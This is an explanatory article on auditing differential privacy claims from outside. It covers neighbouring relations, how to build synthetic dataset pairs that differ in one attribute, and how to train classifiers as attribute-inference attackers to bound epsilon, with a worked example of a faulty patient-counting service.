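# Black-box audits of differential privacy claims using synthetic datasets and attribute-inference attacks

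## What differential privacy promises and what an outsider can test

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for algorithms that compute something from personal data, such as a table of statistics, a trained machine-learning model or an artificial dataset that stands in for the real one. It limits how much any one person's data can change the output. Algorithms meet the standard by adding randomness. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, express how strict the limit is. The US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft have adopted it.

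People who rely on a differential privacy claim often cannot see the code, and few could check the proof. If they can run the algorithm on their own data, they can test the claim with a black-box audit. They invent two datasets that differ in one person's private attribute, run the algorithm many times on each, and train an attacker to tell from an output which dataset was used. If the attacker succeeds more often than the claim allows, the claim is refuted. Researchers call the algorithm or service under test the *mechanism*. A *run* is one execution of the mechanism on one dataset, with fresh randomness.

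### The guarantee

Take a mechanism M and two neighbouring datasets D and D′, which are the same except for one person's data. (How exactly they may differ is part of every claim.) M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability of any outcome with D as the input is at most e^ε times its probability with D′ as the input, plus δ. The same limit holds with D and D′ swapped. Both datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If both were zero, the output distribution would be the same for every dataset, so the mechanism would protect everyone but its output would be useless for learning about the data.

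Delta is a small allowance for outcomes that break the epsilon limit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide to differentially private synthetic data, notes that practitioners usually set delta below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. The guide describes epsilon values below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong.

The guarantee is worst-case. It must hold against an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, and it must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that would never occur in practice. An auditor can therefore test the claim with synthetic data, however unrealistic, and doesn't need any real person's record.

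### What epsilon = 1 permits

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients in a file who have diabetes. A change to one patient's record moves this count by at most 1. The largest change that one person can cause is the *sensitivity* of the query, here 1. The standard way to protect such a number is the Laplace mechanism, which Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) set out in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*. It adds a random number x from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, with density

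(1 / 2b) · e^(−|x| / b), where b = sensitivity / ε

For epsilon = 1, the scale b is 1, and the published count differs from the true count by more than 3 in about 5% of runs.

Two files that differ in one patient's diagnosis could have true counts of 100 and 101. The density of a published value y under the second file, divided by its density under the first, is e^(|y − 100| − |y − 101|). The exponent is the difference between y's distances to two points 1 apart, so it is always between −1 and 1. Therefore, no published value can be more than e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under one file as under the other.

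At epsilon = 1, the guarantee lets an observer's odds on the patient's diagnosis change by a factor of at most 2.72. An observer who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most 73%, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. The limit rises to 7.39 at epsilon = 2, where even odds can become a probability of 88%. At epsilon = 10 it is about 22,000, so the guarantee alone no longer rules out near-certainty. Values of epsilon that large are common in machine learning, and people who claim them tend to hope that the real leakage is much smaller than the proven limit. An audit can provide some quantitative evidence of whether it is.

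### Why a single output shows nothing

Tests of differential privacy have no right answer to compare an output with, as ordinary software tests do. *DP-Auditorium*, a paper on a Google library of privacy tests, attributes this difficulty to differential privacy being a property of the mechanism and not of any individual output.

NIST's *Differential Privacy Bugs and Why They're Hard to Find* describes a programmer who wants to publish twice a count and forgets that doubling the count also doubles its sensitivity. The noise scale stays at 1/ε when it should be 2/ε, so the program delivers only 2ε-differential privacy (the NIST page mistakenly prints ε/2). With a true value of 2,000 and ε = 1, ten outputs of the faulty program lie between 1,998.9 and 2,002.7, and ten of the correct one between 1,996.4 and 2,003.6. Any of these twenty numbers could have come from either program. The fault is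 in the distribution of outputs, which takes hundreds or thousands of runs to see.

### From the guarantee to a test

The link between the definition and an attacker is a property called *post-processing*: any computation on the output that does not go back to the private data keeps the guarantee. An analyst can round a differentially private output, plot it or train a model on it without weakening anyone's protection. The reason is short. Let an attacker map each output to a guess, "value 1" or "value 0". The outputs for which it answers "value 1" form a set, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. So the guess obeys the same inequality as the output itself. (An attacker that flips coins of its own only averages over several such sets.)

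Write TPR, the true-positive rate, for how often the attacker answers "value 1" when the value is 1, and FPR, the false-positive rate, for how often it gives that answer when the value is 0. Then, as Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) put it in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, the guarantee requires

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Under a claim of epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 5% can have a true-positive rate of at most 13.6%. If the attacker's actual true-positive rate is 30% at that false-positive rate, the mechanism does not satisfy the claim. The true-positive rate is then 6 times the false-positive rate, so with delta = 0, epsilon must be at least ln 6, or about 1.79.

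This argument holds for any attacker, whether it is a neural network or a threshold picked by eye. A poor attacker can miss violations, but it cannot make a sound mechanism look unsound, except by chance in a finite number of runs.

A proof and an attack bound the true epsilon from opposite sides. The proof gives an upper bound by showing that no attacker can do better than a certain limit on any pair of datasets. The attack gives a lower bound by showing that an attacker did at least this well on one pair. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, describe the proof as a statement that the risk is "at most this" and the audit as a statement that it is "at least this". If the lower bound is above the claimed upper bound and the auditor has made no mistake, the claim is wrong. The error may be in the proof or in the code, and the audit does not show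 which. If the lower bound is below the claim, the two are compatible, and the true epsilon can be anywhere between them.

A proof of differential privacy must cover all pairs of datasets and all sets of outputs, while an auditor can refute the claim with one pair and one set for which the inequality fails. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) calls this a counterexample. An audit that finds no counterexample covers only the pair it tested. Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, call this narrower property point differential privacy.

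Some counterexamples take almost no work to find. Kifer's *Testing for Differential Privacy Bugs* describes a two-line program that computes an average age and adds Laplace noise. On an empty dataset, the program divides by zero and always returns an error message. On a dataset holding one person aged 120, it never does. The two datasets differ by one person, and no finite epsilon allows the probability of an outcome to change from 0 to 1 between them. An attacker could use this bug to learn someone's birthday by requesting the average age of everyone with a certain name and date of birth, trying one date after another at a negligible epsilon each time, until a query returns no error. An auditor therefore has to count everything an outsider can observe as output, including error messages.

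### What the attacker guesses and what the auditor sees

Haney and colleagues, like most of the auditing literature, use *membership inference*, in which the attacker guesses whether a person's record was in the data. In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows that the person is in the data, and perhaps everything else about them, and guesses one missing value. The more natural test depends on which fact is secret. At a large hospital, for example, the secret may be a patient's diagnosis rather than the fact that they are a patient. Haney and colleagues consider their framework straightforward to adapt to attribute inference, though they had not tried it. Attribute inference has also been used to attack systems that answer questions about a private database, and *QuerySnout* (2022) automates the search for such attacks.

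Audits also differ in how much of the mechanism the auditor can see. An auditor with *black-box* access chooses the input and sees only the final output, while *white-box* access also opens up the internal workings. In machine learning, according to *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024), white-box access can mean reading a model's inner parameters and inserting arbitrary gradients (the update signals of the training process). Earlier audits of private training had come close to the proven bound only with white-box access. Annamalai and De Cristofaro narrowed the gap for black-box audits by starting the training from deliberately unfavourable initial parameters. Using a 1,000-record sample of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they obtained a lower bound of 7.21 for a proven epsilon of 10.

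Cebere and colleagues use *grey-box* access to mean that the auditor can instrument the code. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with identical randomness and compares the sensitivity the programmer declared at each step with the actual change. This takes little computation and locates the bug. A black-box test of a long pipeline may need a prohibitive number of runs, and its result applies only to the pipeline as a whole. However, it catches faults from any source in the system as it really runs, and the owner does not have to share the code.

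In a black-box audit with an attribute swap, the auditor writes down the exact claim, including its epsilon, delta and definition of neighbouring datasets, and builds two datasets that differ in one private attribute of one record. After many runs on each dataset, the auditor trains an attacker on some of the outputs and measures its error rate on held-out outputs from each dataset. A formula converts the two error rates into the smallest epsilon compatible with them at a stated confidence level, which the auditor compares with the claimed epsilon.

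### Where the method comes from and who uses it

Testing of this kind took shape in 2018, in response to errors in published work. Many published algorithms, including some by experts, violated the privacy they claimed, and some papers were written only to point out mistakes in others. Ding and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first counterexample generator. It runs the mechanism on short pairs of inputs and searches simple sets of outputs, such as intervals of numbers, for the one whose frequency differs most suspiciously between the two inputs. It then tests that set on fresh runs, because a search through many candidates can turn up suspicious differences by chance. The program found counterexamples within a few seconds for faulty versions of several well-known algorithms. In parallel, Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues (2018) developed *DP-Finder*, which treats the search for a good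 counterexample as an optimisation problem.

A list of intervals is of little help when outputs are complicated. *DP-Sniper* (Bichsel, Steffen and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a classifier to predict which of two inputs produced an output, then converts the classifier into a nearly optimal attack. In a talk on the method, Bichsel (2022) gave an example of a violation it can catch, in which an implementation of the Laplace mechanism with a claimed epsilon of 0.1 did not satisfy even 0.25. The formula was correct, but the way computers round numbers caused the violation.

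Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) brought auditing to machine learning in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They studied DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, which caps the influence of each training example and adds noise at every step. They planted a few manipulated examples in the training data and tested whether they could detect them from the finished model. Their lower bounds on the privacy loss came within roughly a factor of ten of the proven upper bound. Better proofs had already tightened that upper bound more than a thousandfold, and the attacks showed that another improvement of that size was impossible. They compared the role of their attacks to that of codebreaking in the design of ciphers, and did not present the results as a measurement of privacy because nobody can anticipate all future attacks.

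Researchers still run audits to learn how loose a proof's privacy bound is. Developers run them to find bugs before release. Ding and colleagues had this use in mind, and Desfontaines, a co-author of the grey-box tool, wants privacy tests to run automatically alongside a program's other tests. Customers and regulators deal with proprietary systems and, as Shi and Ma point out, usually can't see their inner workings. In March 2025 NIST published guidelines to help organisations evaluate differential privacy claims, and these mention the vendor who promises that re-identification will be impossible. An honest vendor's bug is easier to detect than a deliberate back door. Ding and colleagues warn that their generator is not meant for catching a rogue developer who hides one, because a violation that occurs with extremely small probability may never turn up in the runs.

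## Fixing the claim and building two datasets that differ in one attribute

An audit compares a measured epsilon with a claimed one, which makes sense only if both refer to the same kind of difference between datasets. A claim of "epsilon = 1" does not specify that difference. In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) treat the neighbouring relation, the rule that decides which datasets count as neighbours, as part of the claim and require the auditor to fix it before the audit. An auditor who picks the relation after seeing the result can report the same number as either a pass or a violation.

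### What to write down before the first run

Most claims use one of two relations. Under the *add/remove* relation, one of the neighbouring datasets has one more record than the other and they are otherwise identical. Under the *replace-one* relation, they have the same size and differ in the content of one record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) calls add/remove "unbounded" and replace-one "bounded" or "edit", and also lists a *zero-out* relation, in which a special empty record replaces a real one. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) adds a relation that allows both kinds of change, and notes that work on differential privacy often glosses over the choice. If a vendor's documentation does too, the auditor has to ask. Machine learning claims usually use add/remove. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan,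 Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most software libraries for private training, such as Opacus, compute epsilon under that relation.

The auditor also notes the unit that the claim protects. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines each neighbouring relation for both single records and users, where all of a user's records appear, disappear or change together. In a table of hospital visits, a record-level claim of epsilon = 1 protects one visit. Changing the diagnosis in all the records of a patient with 20 visits takes 20 neighbouring steps, which together can change a probability by a factor of up to e^20. The auditor therefore changes exactly one row to test a record-level claim, and every row that belongs to the target person to test a user-level claim.

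The auditor also needs to know how many releases the budget covers, because each new release from the same data with fresh noise gives an attacker more information. With delta = 0, the epsilons add, so ten releases at epsilon = 1 can have a combined epsilon of 10. If the vendor's epsilon applies to each monthly report, one run of the audit is one report, but if it applies to a whole year, one run is twelve reports, and the attacker may use them all. Under a claim of epsilon = 1 per report, an auditor who shows the attacker two reports at a time has to compare the result with epsilon = 2.

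Most mechanisms receive some information besides the data, such as the list of columns, the permitted categories, the minimum and maximum of each numerical column and sometimes the number of records. The privacy claim does not cover information treated as public. For example, a mechanism can publish the exact number of records and still satisfy a replace-one claim, because neighbouring datasets always have the same size. Under an add/remove claim, publishing the exact size would distinguish every pair of neighbours with certainty. For each public item, the auditor records whether the user supplies it or the software reads it from the data.

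If the auditor can set epsilon and delta, it is worth testing more than one setting, because a fault may break the claim at some values and not at others. One of the faulty programs that Ding and colleagues tested publishes a histogram (a table of counts by category) with Laplace noise of scale ε instead of 1/ε. At a claimed epsilon of 0.2, the true value is 5, so the program is less private than claimed. At a claimed 1.5, the true value is 0.67, so it is more private than it needs to be, and at exactly 1 the fault has no effect.

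### Why the relation decides the verdict

Swapping one attribute in one record produces neighbouring datasets under the replace-one relation. Under add/remove it takes two steps, since the auditor has to remove the record with the old value and add one with the new value. Let D and D′ be the two datasets and D⁻ the dataset without the target record. An add/remove claim limits each step:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D⁻) ∈ S] + δ

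Pr[M(D⁻) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Substituting the second line into the first gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

An add/remove claim of (ε, δ) implies a guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) for a swap. A claim of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 becomes ε = 2 and δ ≈ 0.000037. At ε = 8, the conversion multiplies δ by almost 3,000.

A correct mechanism can use all of this allowance. Suppose a service publishes counts of patients with and without diabetes, adding independent Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each. Adding or removing a patient changes one count by 1, so the service satisfies its claimed epsilon under add/remove. Changing a patient's diagnosis raises one count by 1 and lowers the other by 1.

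Suppose ε = 1 and the true counts are (101, 100) in one file and (100, 101) in the other. Consider the outputs in which the first published number is at least 101 and the second is at most 100. With the first file, each noise term only needs the right sign, which happens in 25% of runs. With the second file, the noise must be at least 1 in the first cell and at most −1 in the second, which happens in 3.4% of runs. The ratio is 7.39, or e², so the swap produces a privacy loss of exactly 2ε even though the service works correctly. An audit that swaps diagnoses could therefore report a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, which would refute a replace-one claim of 1 but is compatible with an add/remove claim of 1.

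The doubling is an upper bound, and many mechanisms stay below it. If the service publishes only the number of patients with diabetes, a swap changes that number by 1 and adding a patient changes it by at most 1, so ε is the same under both relations. If the service publishes both counts with Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends on the Euclidean length of the change, which a swap raises from 1 to √2 rather than 2. For private training with DP-SGD, Pradhan and colleagues recommend computing the replace-one epsilon numerically, because this gives a considerably lower figure than the general conversion.

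An auditor with black-box access usually can't tell which of these cases applies, so they must allow the full 2ε when testing an add/remove claim with a swap. A bound between ε and 2ε is then inconclusive, but the auditor can switch to a pair in which only one dataset contains the target record, where the limit is ε.

Pradhan and colleagues showed that the difference matters in practice. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune the last layer of an image-recognition model on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, repeating this 2,500 times, half the time with a target record and half with a replacement. One kind of replacement was the same photograph with a wrong label, which is an attribute swap. When each training step used a large share of the data, the measured leakage exceeded the epsilon that standard accounting reports for add/remove but remained consistent with the epsilon computed for replacement. The effect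 was weaker for models trained from scratch on shopping records, where planted gradients pushed the leakage above the add/remove epsilon but planted records did not. Someone who wants to protect a diagnosis and reads the epsilon off a standard library will therefore overestimate the protection, although these results don't point to a bug in the training software.

Researchers disagree about which neighboring relation is stronger. D'Silva and colleagues report that people generally regard replace-one as weaker at the same epsilon, because it excludes changes of membership. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) chooses replacement because it protects better against attacks on attributes. Both are right, the first about protecting membership and the second about protecting attributes. For an audit that swaps attributes, a replace-one claim is stricter, and a violation of it is easier to show.

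### Claims that protect a single attribute

Some mechanisms protect only one column and treat the rest of each record as public. The best-known case is *label privacy*, which protects the value a model learns to predict, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, give several reasons for singling out the label. It may be the only sensitive part of the record, and models memorise it more readily than other attributes because it enters the training objective most directly. Developers also can't leave the label out of a model, although they can leave out a sensitive feature.

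Pradhan and colleagues describe label privacy as a special case of the replace-one relation in which only the label changes. The claim then covers only attribute swaps, and the limit is ε.

Kalemaj and colleagues use a different definition, based on a *simulator*. This is a procedure that receives all the other records and the target's public columns, but not the protected value, and has to imitate the mechanism's output to within ε and δ. Two datasets that differ only in the protected value give the simulator the same input. Each of the two real output distributions can be up to ε away from the simulator's, so the limit on the distance between them is 2ε.

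| Form of the claim (epsilon = 1, delta = 0) | Largest epsilon allowed for an attribute swap in one record |
|---|---|
| Replace-one | 1 |
| Add/remove | 2 |
| Zero-out | 2 |
| Label or attribute privacy, defined by a swap | 1 |
| Label or attribute privacy, defined by a simulator | 2 |

Swapping one attribute can also be too weak a test when the claim covers the whole record. Suppose a service publishes three separate tables of counts, by diagnosis, by sex and by age group. Replacing a whole record can change two cells in each table, or six in all, so a replace-one claim of epsilon = 1 needs Laplace noise of scale 6. Swapping only the diagnosis changes two cells and uses a third of the budget. If the noise were half as large as it should be, the true epsilon would be 2, but an audit using only this swap would measure at most 0.67 and miss the violation. For claims about whole records, it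 makes sense to add a second pair of datasets in which the target differs in every attribute.

### Building the pair

The construction itself is short:

1. Invent the background records, which stay the same in every run.
2. Add the target record and fill in every column except the private one.
3. Choose two values for the private attribute, both from the public list of permitted values, and save one file with each.
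4. Compare the two files cell by cell and confirm that exactly one cell differs.
5. Before each run, toss a fair coin, submit the file it selects, and store the result of the toss together with the output.

*What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes a more general version of this as a game. To test a replace-one claim, an adversary chooses two versions of the target record, a challenger adds one of them to the background, and the adversary guesses from the output which one was added. In an attribute swap, the two versions differ in only one column.

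If the private attribute is a number, the two values should be as far apart as the public range permits. Suppose a service publishes a noisy sum of ages, where each age must be between 0 and 120. Changing the target's age from 40 to 41 moves the sum by 1 and uses 1/120 of the budget, while changing it from 0 to 120 uses all of it.

The coin is there to deal with correlations. In real data, a 70-year-old who takes a common diabetes drug very probably has diabetes. An attacker who knows this can guess the diagnosis correctly nine times out of ten without looking at the mechanism's output, and the success says nothing about the mechanism. Kalemaj and colleagues call it a common pitfall of attribute-inference attacks to misjudge this baseline. With the coin, the target has diabetes in about half of the runs, whatever their age and medication. No one can do better than 50% without the output,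 so any reliable advantage over 50% must come from the output. (Auditors who can't randomise the attribute, because they are working with real people's records, have to estimate the baseline instead.)

Measuring the attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates separately also helps avoid mistaking a guess based on other attributes for a privacy leak. If an attacker always answers "diabetes" because of the medication, both rates are 100%, which is compatible with every epsilon.

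Tossing the coin before each run prevents an attacker from succeeding just by recognising the software version. If the auditor finished all the runs with one value first and the vendor updated the service halfway through the audit, outputs from the two halves might differ for reasons unrelated to the target.

An auditor can also randomise the private column for everyone, as Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) do in *DeSIA*, their attack on published tables of counts. They draw each person's sensitive value uniformly at random, so that the attack measures only what the tables reveal and not what anyone could infer from the other columns. A lower bound from such an experiment is still valid, because the privacy inequality holds for every possible set of other records and therefore also on average over them. But randomising everyone's value makes the attack harder. In a file of 1,000 people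 with random yes-or-no values, the number of yeses varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 16, while the target's value changes it by only 1. Fixing the other records and randomising only the target's value avoids this problem, because the attacker then knows all the other records, as the guarantee allows.

### Which records reveal the most

A vendor can't dismiss a counterexample as unrealistic unless the claim restricts the input, for instance to files with at least 100 records. If it does, the auditor notes the restriction and stays within it. Realistic data still helps persuade people that a fault matters. D'Silva and colleagues, who audited a program that releases graphs, started with a trivial edge case and then showed that the violation persisted on real-world data.

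In most audits the background should be small. Its size doesn't matter for a plain noisy count, because the noise is the same for ten records as for a million. It can matter a great deal for a synthetic data generator, which estimates proportions from the data and then draws artificial rows at random. If each row has a 50% chance of a "yes", the random draw alone gives the number of yeses a standard deviation of about 16 for 1,000 rows and 1.6 for 10 rows. If the input has as many rows as the output, changing one input value shifts the expected number of yeses by about 1 in both cases, so the change is easier to detect with 10 rows.

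However, generators often fail on very small datasets. Annamalai and colleagues could not get any of their six generators to work on an empty dataset, so they used two background records for five of them and four for the sixth. They point out that such a failure is technically a violation, but an audit that stops there will miss other faults.

They also found that the most revealing pair depends on the implementation. One implementation of PrivBayes, a widely used generator, had a claimed epsilon of 4. A tiny file with three columns gave a lower bound of 1.38, which rose to 2.64 when the target record duplicated one already in the file. In another implementation, the duplicate made almost no difference. An auditor therefore can't assume that the best pair from an earlier audit of the same method will also be the best for a new one.

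Earlier black-box attacks on MST, a generator that won a NIST competition, gave a bound of about zero on all of the tiny files. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, later came close to the proven limit with a very simple pair of datasets. One consists of ten identical records, [0, 0, 0], and the other has an additional record, [1, 1, 1]. In each of the three columns, the additional record adds 1 to a cell that would otherwise be empty. Gaussian differential privacy compares the attacker's task to telling apart two bell curves whose means are mu apart. They measured a mu of 0.43, where the theory implied 0.45. The choice of datasets doesn't fully explain the improvement, because their attacker could also see some of the generator's internal noisy counts, and they attribute the earlier zeros to a badly chosen decision threshold.

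With more complicated mechanisms, it helps to look for a target that stands out. Annamalai and colleagues shortlisted the 100 most vulnerable records in a dataset, ran a small attack 64 times on each, and kept the record on which the attack did best. Pradhan and colleagues trained a reference model without privacy and chose the example on which it was least confident. For the label swap, they picked the wrong label whose gradient pointed furthest away from the true label's gradient.

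Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimise the target records themselves in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*. Records optimised for a small model trained without differential privacy still worked against larger models trained with DP-SGD. An auditor who pays for each run of a commercial service can therefore do most of the search on their own computer.

### Searching for a pair by program

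*Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (2021) divides the search for a violation into finding two databases that lead to large leakage and finding the set of outputs that reveals it. Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025) write in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* that simple rules of thumb can typically guide the choice of databases.

StatDP, the counterexample generator of Ding and colleagues, builds pairs of inputs from a short list of patterns. Each input is a list of query answers, and the patterns include one answer going up, all going up, and half going up while the others go down. StatDP detected the histogram with the wrong noise scale by comparing [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] with [2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Short inputs like these run quickly, and a developer can trace them through the code by hand.

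DP-Finder, by Bichsel and colleagues, replaces the list with numerical optimisation. It starts from a random pair of inputs and a random set of outputs, then adjusts them to increase the estimated leakage. In one example, the algorithm under test reports which of two counts exceed a threshold. DP-Finder started from the inputs [7.4, 4.7] and [8.1, 4.6] and ended at [49.4, 49.4] and [50.4, 50.4], where both counts change by the full amount allowed and in the same direction. The most revealing output was the report that neither count exceeds the threshold.

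DP-Finder and StatDP aren't fully black-box. DP-Finder needs the program's code, which it rewrites as a smooth function. StatDP runs some mechanisms with the noise switched off, and may analyse the source code to choose additional parameters. An auditor of a closed service can use the dataset finders in *DP-Auditorium*, which need only the outputs. They choose pairs of datasets from a grid, at random, or by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next pair. The grid works well when the auditor already suspects a particular bug, but only optimisation found some other bugs.

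Searches that run a program repeatedly can miss faults in code that rarely executes. *CheckDP* (2020) analyses the program instead and finds violations in seconds, but this again requires access to the code.

### Pairs that test the wrong thing

A badly built pair of datasets can make a sound mechanism look broken. The most common cause is probably an accidental change to a public input. Suppose a service asks its users for the minimum and maximum of each column and declares them public, and the auditor's script computes them from the file. When the auditor changes the target's income from 50,000 to 5 million, the maximum that the script passes to the service changes too, which may change the amount of noise or the income brackets in the output. The attacker will succeed almost every time, but this doesn't disprove the claim, because the two runs differed in an input that the claim doesn't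 protect. To avoid this error, the auditor fixes the range once and passes the same values in every run.

If the software reads the range from the data and nobody has declared it public, the same pair is a valid counterexample. *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) tested this with two generators and four ways of grouping numerical values, at epsilon = 1 and with a target outside the range of the other records. The attack was almost perfectly accurate in every case. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) also ran the comparison with targets inside the range, and identifies the minimum and maximum of numerical columns as highly informative for an attacker.

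A fault this large hides all the others, so Annamalai and colleagues built their later pairs with the same set of values in both datasets, which revealed a further fault in one of the generators. The same precaution applies to attributes with only two values. If the target is the only person in a small file with the condition, swapping the diagnosis removes "yes" from the file, and software that reads its categories from the data may then drop that category from the output. Including at least one background record with each value is enough to prevent this.

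Tools that search for pairs can also use the wrong definition of neighbours. DP-Finder's example treats two lists of counts as neighbours if every count differs by at most 1, and *DP-Auditorium* notes that the later tool DP-Sniper uses a similar relation. This works for counts of five diseases, since one person may have all of them, but not for a histogram of five age groups, where each person belongs to exactly one. Going from [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] to [2, 2, 2, 2, 2] in that histogram means adding five people, so a correct program with a claimed epsilon of 1 would show a leakage of 5. StatDP avoids the problem by requiring its user to specify how the answers may differ.

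Derived columns can also make the two datasets differ in more than one attribute. If a risk score in the file depends on the diagnosis, a script that changes the diagnosis and recalculates the score will change two cells. The two files are still neighbours under a replace-one claim for whole records, but not under a claim that protects only the diagnosis.

### The running example

Consider an invented service that counts patients. A hospital uploads a file and names a medical condition, and the service returns the number of people in the file who have it, plus Laplace noise. The auditor's notes look like this:

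| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claimed privacy | epsilon = 1, delta = 0 |
| Relation | replace-one |
| Protected unit | one record, with one record per patient |
| Budget covers | one release |
| Public inputs | column names, permitted values, number of records |
| Output | one number |

The correct noise scale for this count is 1, but a programming error makes the service use 0.5. Its true epsilon is therefore 1/0.5 = 2, which the auditor doesn't know.

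The auditor invents 200 background patients, of whom 100 have the condition, and one target patient whose diagnosis depends on the coin. The true count is 101 if the target has the condition and 100 otherwise. Under the claim, any published value can be at most 2.72 times as likely with one file as with the other. With the faulty noise, every value of 101 or more is 7.39 times as likely when the target has the condition. To detect this, the auditor needs many runs and a rule for guessing the diagnosis from the published number.

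If the vendor had claimed epsilon = 1 under add/remove instead, no number of runs on this pair could refute the claim, because the limit for a swap would be 2, which is exactly what the faulty service leaks. The auditor would have to compare a file that includes the target, recorded as having the condition, with one that omits the target. The true counts would again be 101 and 100 and the leakage would still be 2, but the limit would be 1.

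## Training an attacker to infer the attribute from the outputs

The auditor of the patient-counting service has two files, with true counts of 101 and 100, and can request as many noisy counts as time and money allow. A rule for guessing the diagnosis from a noisy count is easy to find, since a higher count makes 101 more likely. Finding a rule is much harder when the output is a synthetic dataset of 50 rows. A classical theorem gives the best rule for any output, but applying it directly requires knowing the mechanism's output distributions. A black-box auditor doesn't know them, and so approximates the rule by training a classifier on labelled outputs.

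### The best possible attacker

Let p(y) be the probability density of an output y when the target's value is 0, and q(y) its density when the value is 1. The *likelihood ratio* is q(y)/p(y). According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best attacker answers "value 1" whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold η. As Askin and colleagues explain, no attacker with the same false-positive rate can have a lower false-negative rate. If many outputs have a ratio of exactly η, the attacker tosses a biased coin to choose its answer for each of them.

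If the attacker answers "value 1" for an output y, this adds p(y) to its false-positive rate and q(y) to its true-positive rate. To get the most true positives for a given false-positive rate, it should start with the outputs that have the highest ratio q(y)/p(y) and work downwards.

Ranking the outputs by likelihood ratio also shortens the search for a violation. A mechanism with 20 possible outputs has 2^20 sets of outputs, more than a million, and *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* calls choosing among such sets a major obstacle to testing. With the ranking, the auditor only has to consider the top output, the top two, and so on.

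In the running example, the faulty service adds noise of scale 0.5, so the ratio is

q(y) / p(y) = e^(2(|y − 100| − |y − 101|))

It equals 1/7.39 for every number up to 100, rises between 100 and 101, and stays at 7.39 above 101. Since it never falls as y increases, the best attacker compares the published number with a threshold. The table shows four thresholds. The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which is the epsilon that these rates imply when delta is 0.

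| Answer "has the condition" from | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Correct guesses | Implied epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.5 | 81.6% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 1.49 |
| 101 | 50.0% | 6.8% | 71.6% | 2.00 |
| 102 | 6.8% | 0.92% | 52.9% | 2.00 |
| 104 | 0.12% | 0.017% | 50.1% | 2.00 |

The best threshold for estimating epsilon is around 101, higher than the 100.5 that gives the most correct guesses. At 100.5, the attacker also accepts numbers between 100.5 and 101, whose ratio is below the maximum, and this lowers the estimate. Thresholds above 101 have the maximum ratio, but it is hard to measure because few outputs exceed them. With 1,000 runs on each file, a threshold of 104 would produce about one true positive and probably no false positives, which is too few to estimate epsilon.

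### What a classifier learns from labelled outputs

Suppose that half of the auditor's outputs come from each dataset. Among the outputs near y, the expected share that come from value 1 is

s(y) = q(y) / (p(y) + q(y)) = r / (1 + r), where r = q(y) / p(y)

A classifier that predicts probabilities estimates this share from examples. Because s increases with r, ranking outputs by s gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio r. Answering "value 1" when s exceeds t is the same as answering it when r exceeds t/(1 − t). The auditor therefore approximates the best attacker without a formula for the mechanism.

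The predicted probabilities can be wrong as long as the ranking is right. In the running example, the true share rises from 12% to 88% and then stays there. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability, can't reproduce this plateau, so it will give a published count of 110 a probability close to 100%. But it still ranks the outputs by the count, so the auditor can find the threshold of 101 from its scores.

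In *Eureka*, Lu, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues proved a general link between estimating privacy parameters and finding the classifier with the fewest errors. That classifier corresponds to a threshold of r = 1, but an auditor usually wants a different one. Askin and colleagues get the effect of a different threshold by replacing a fixed share of one dataset's outputs with a blank symbol before training, so the classifier needs stronger evidence to guess that dataset.

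They use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new output by a majority vote among the most similar training outputs, because its error provably approaches the minimum possible as the training data grows. This guarantee requires a lot of data. To audit a noisy sum of ten numbers, they trained the classifier on between 1 million and 100 million runs. An auditor who only wants a lower bound on epsilon doesn't need the guarantee, because any attacker gives a valid lower bound.

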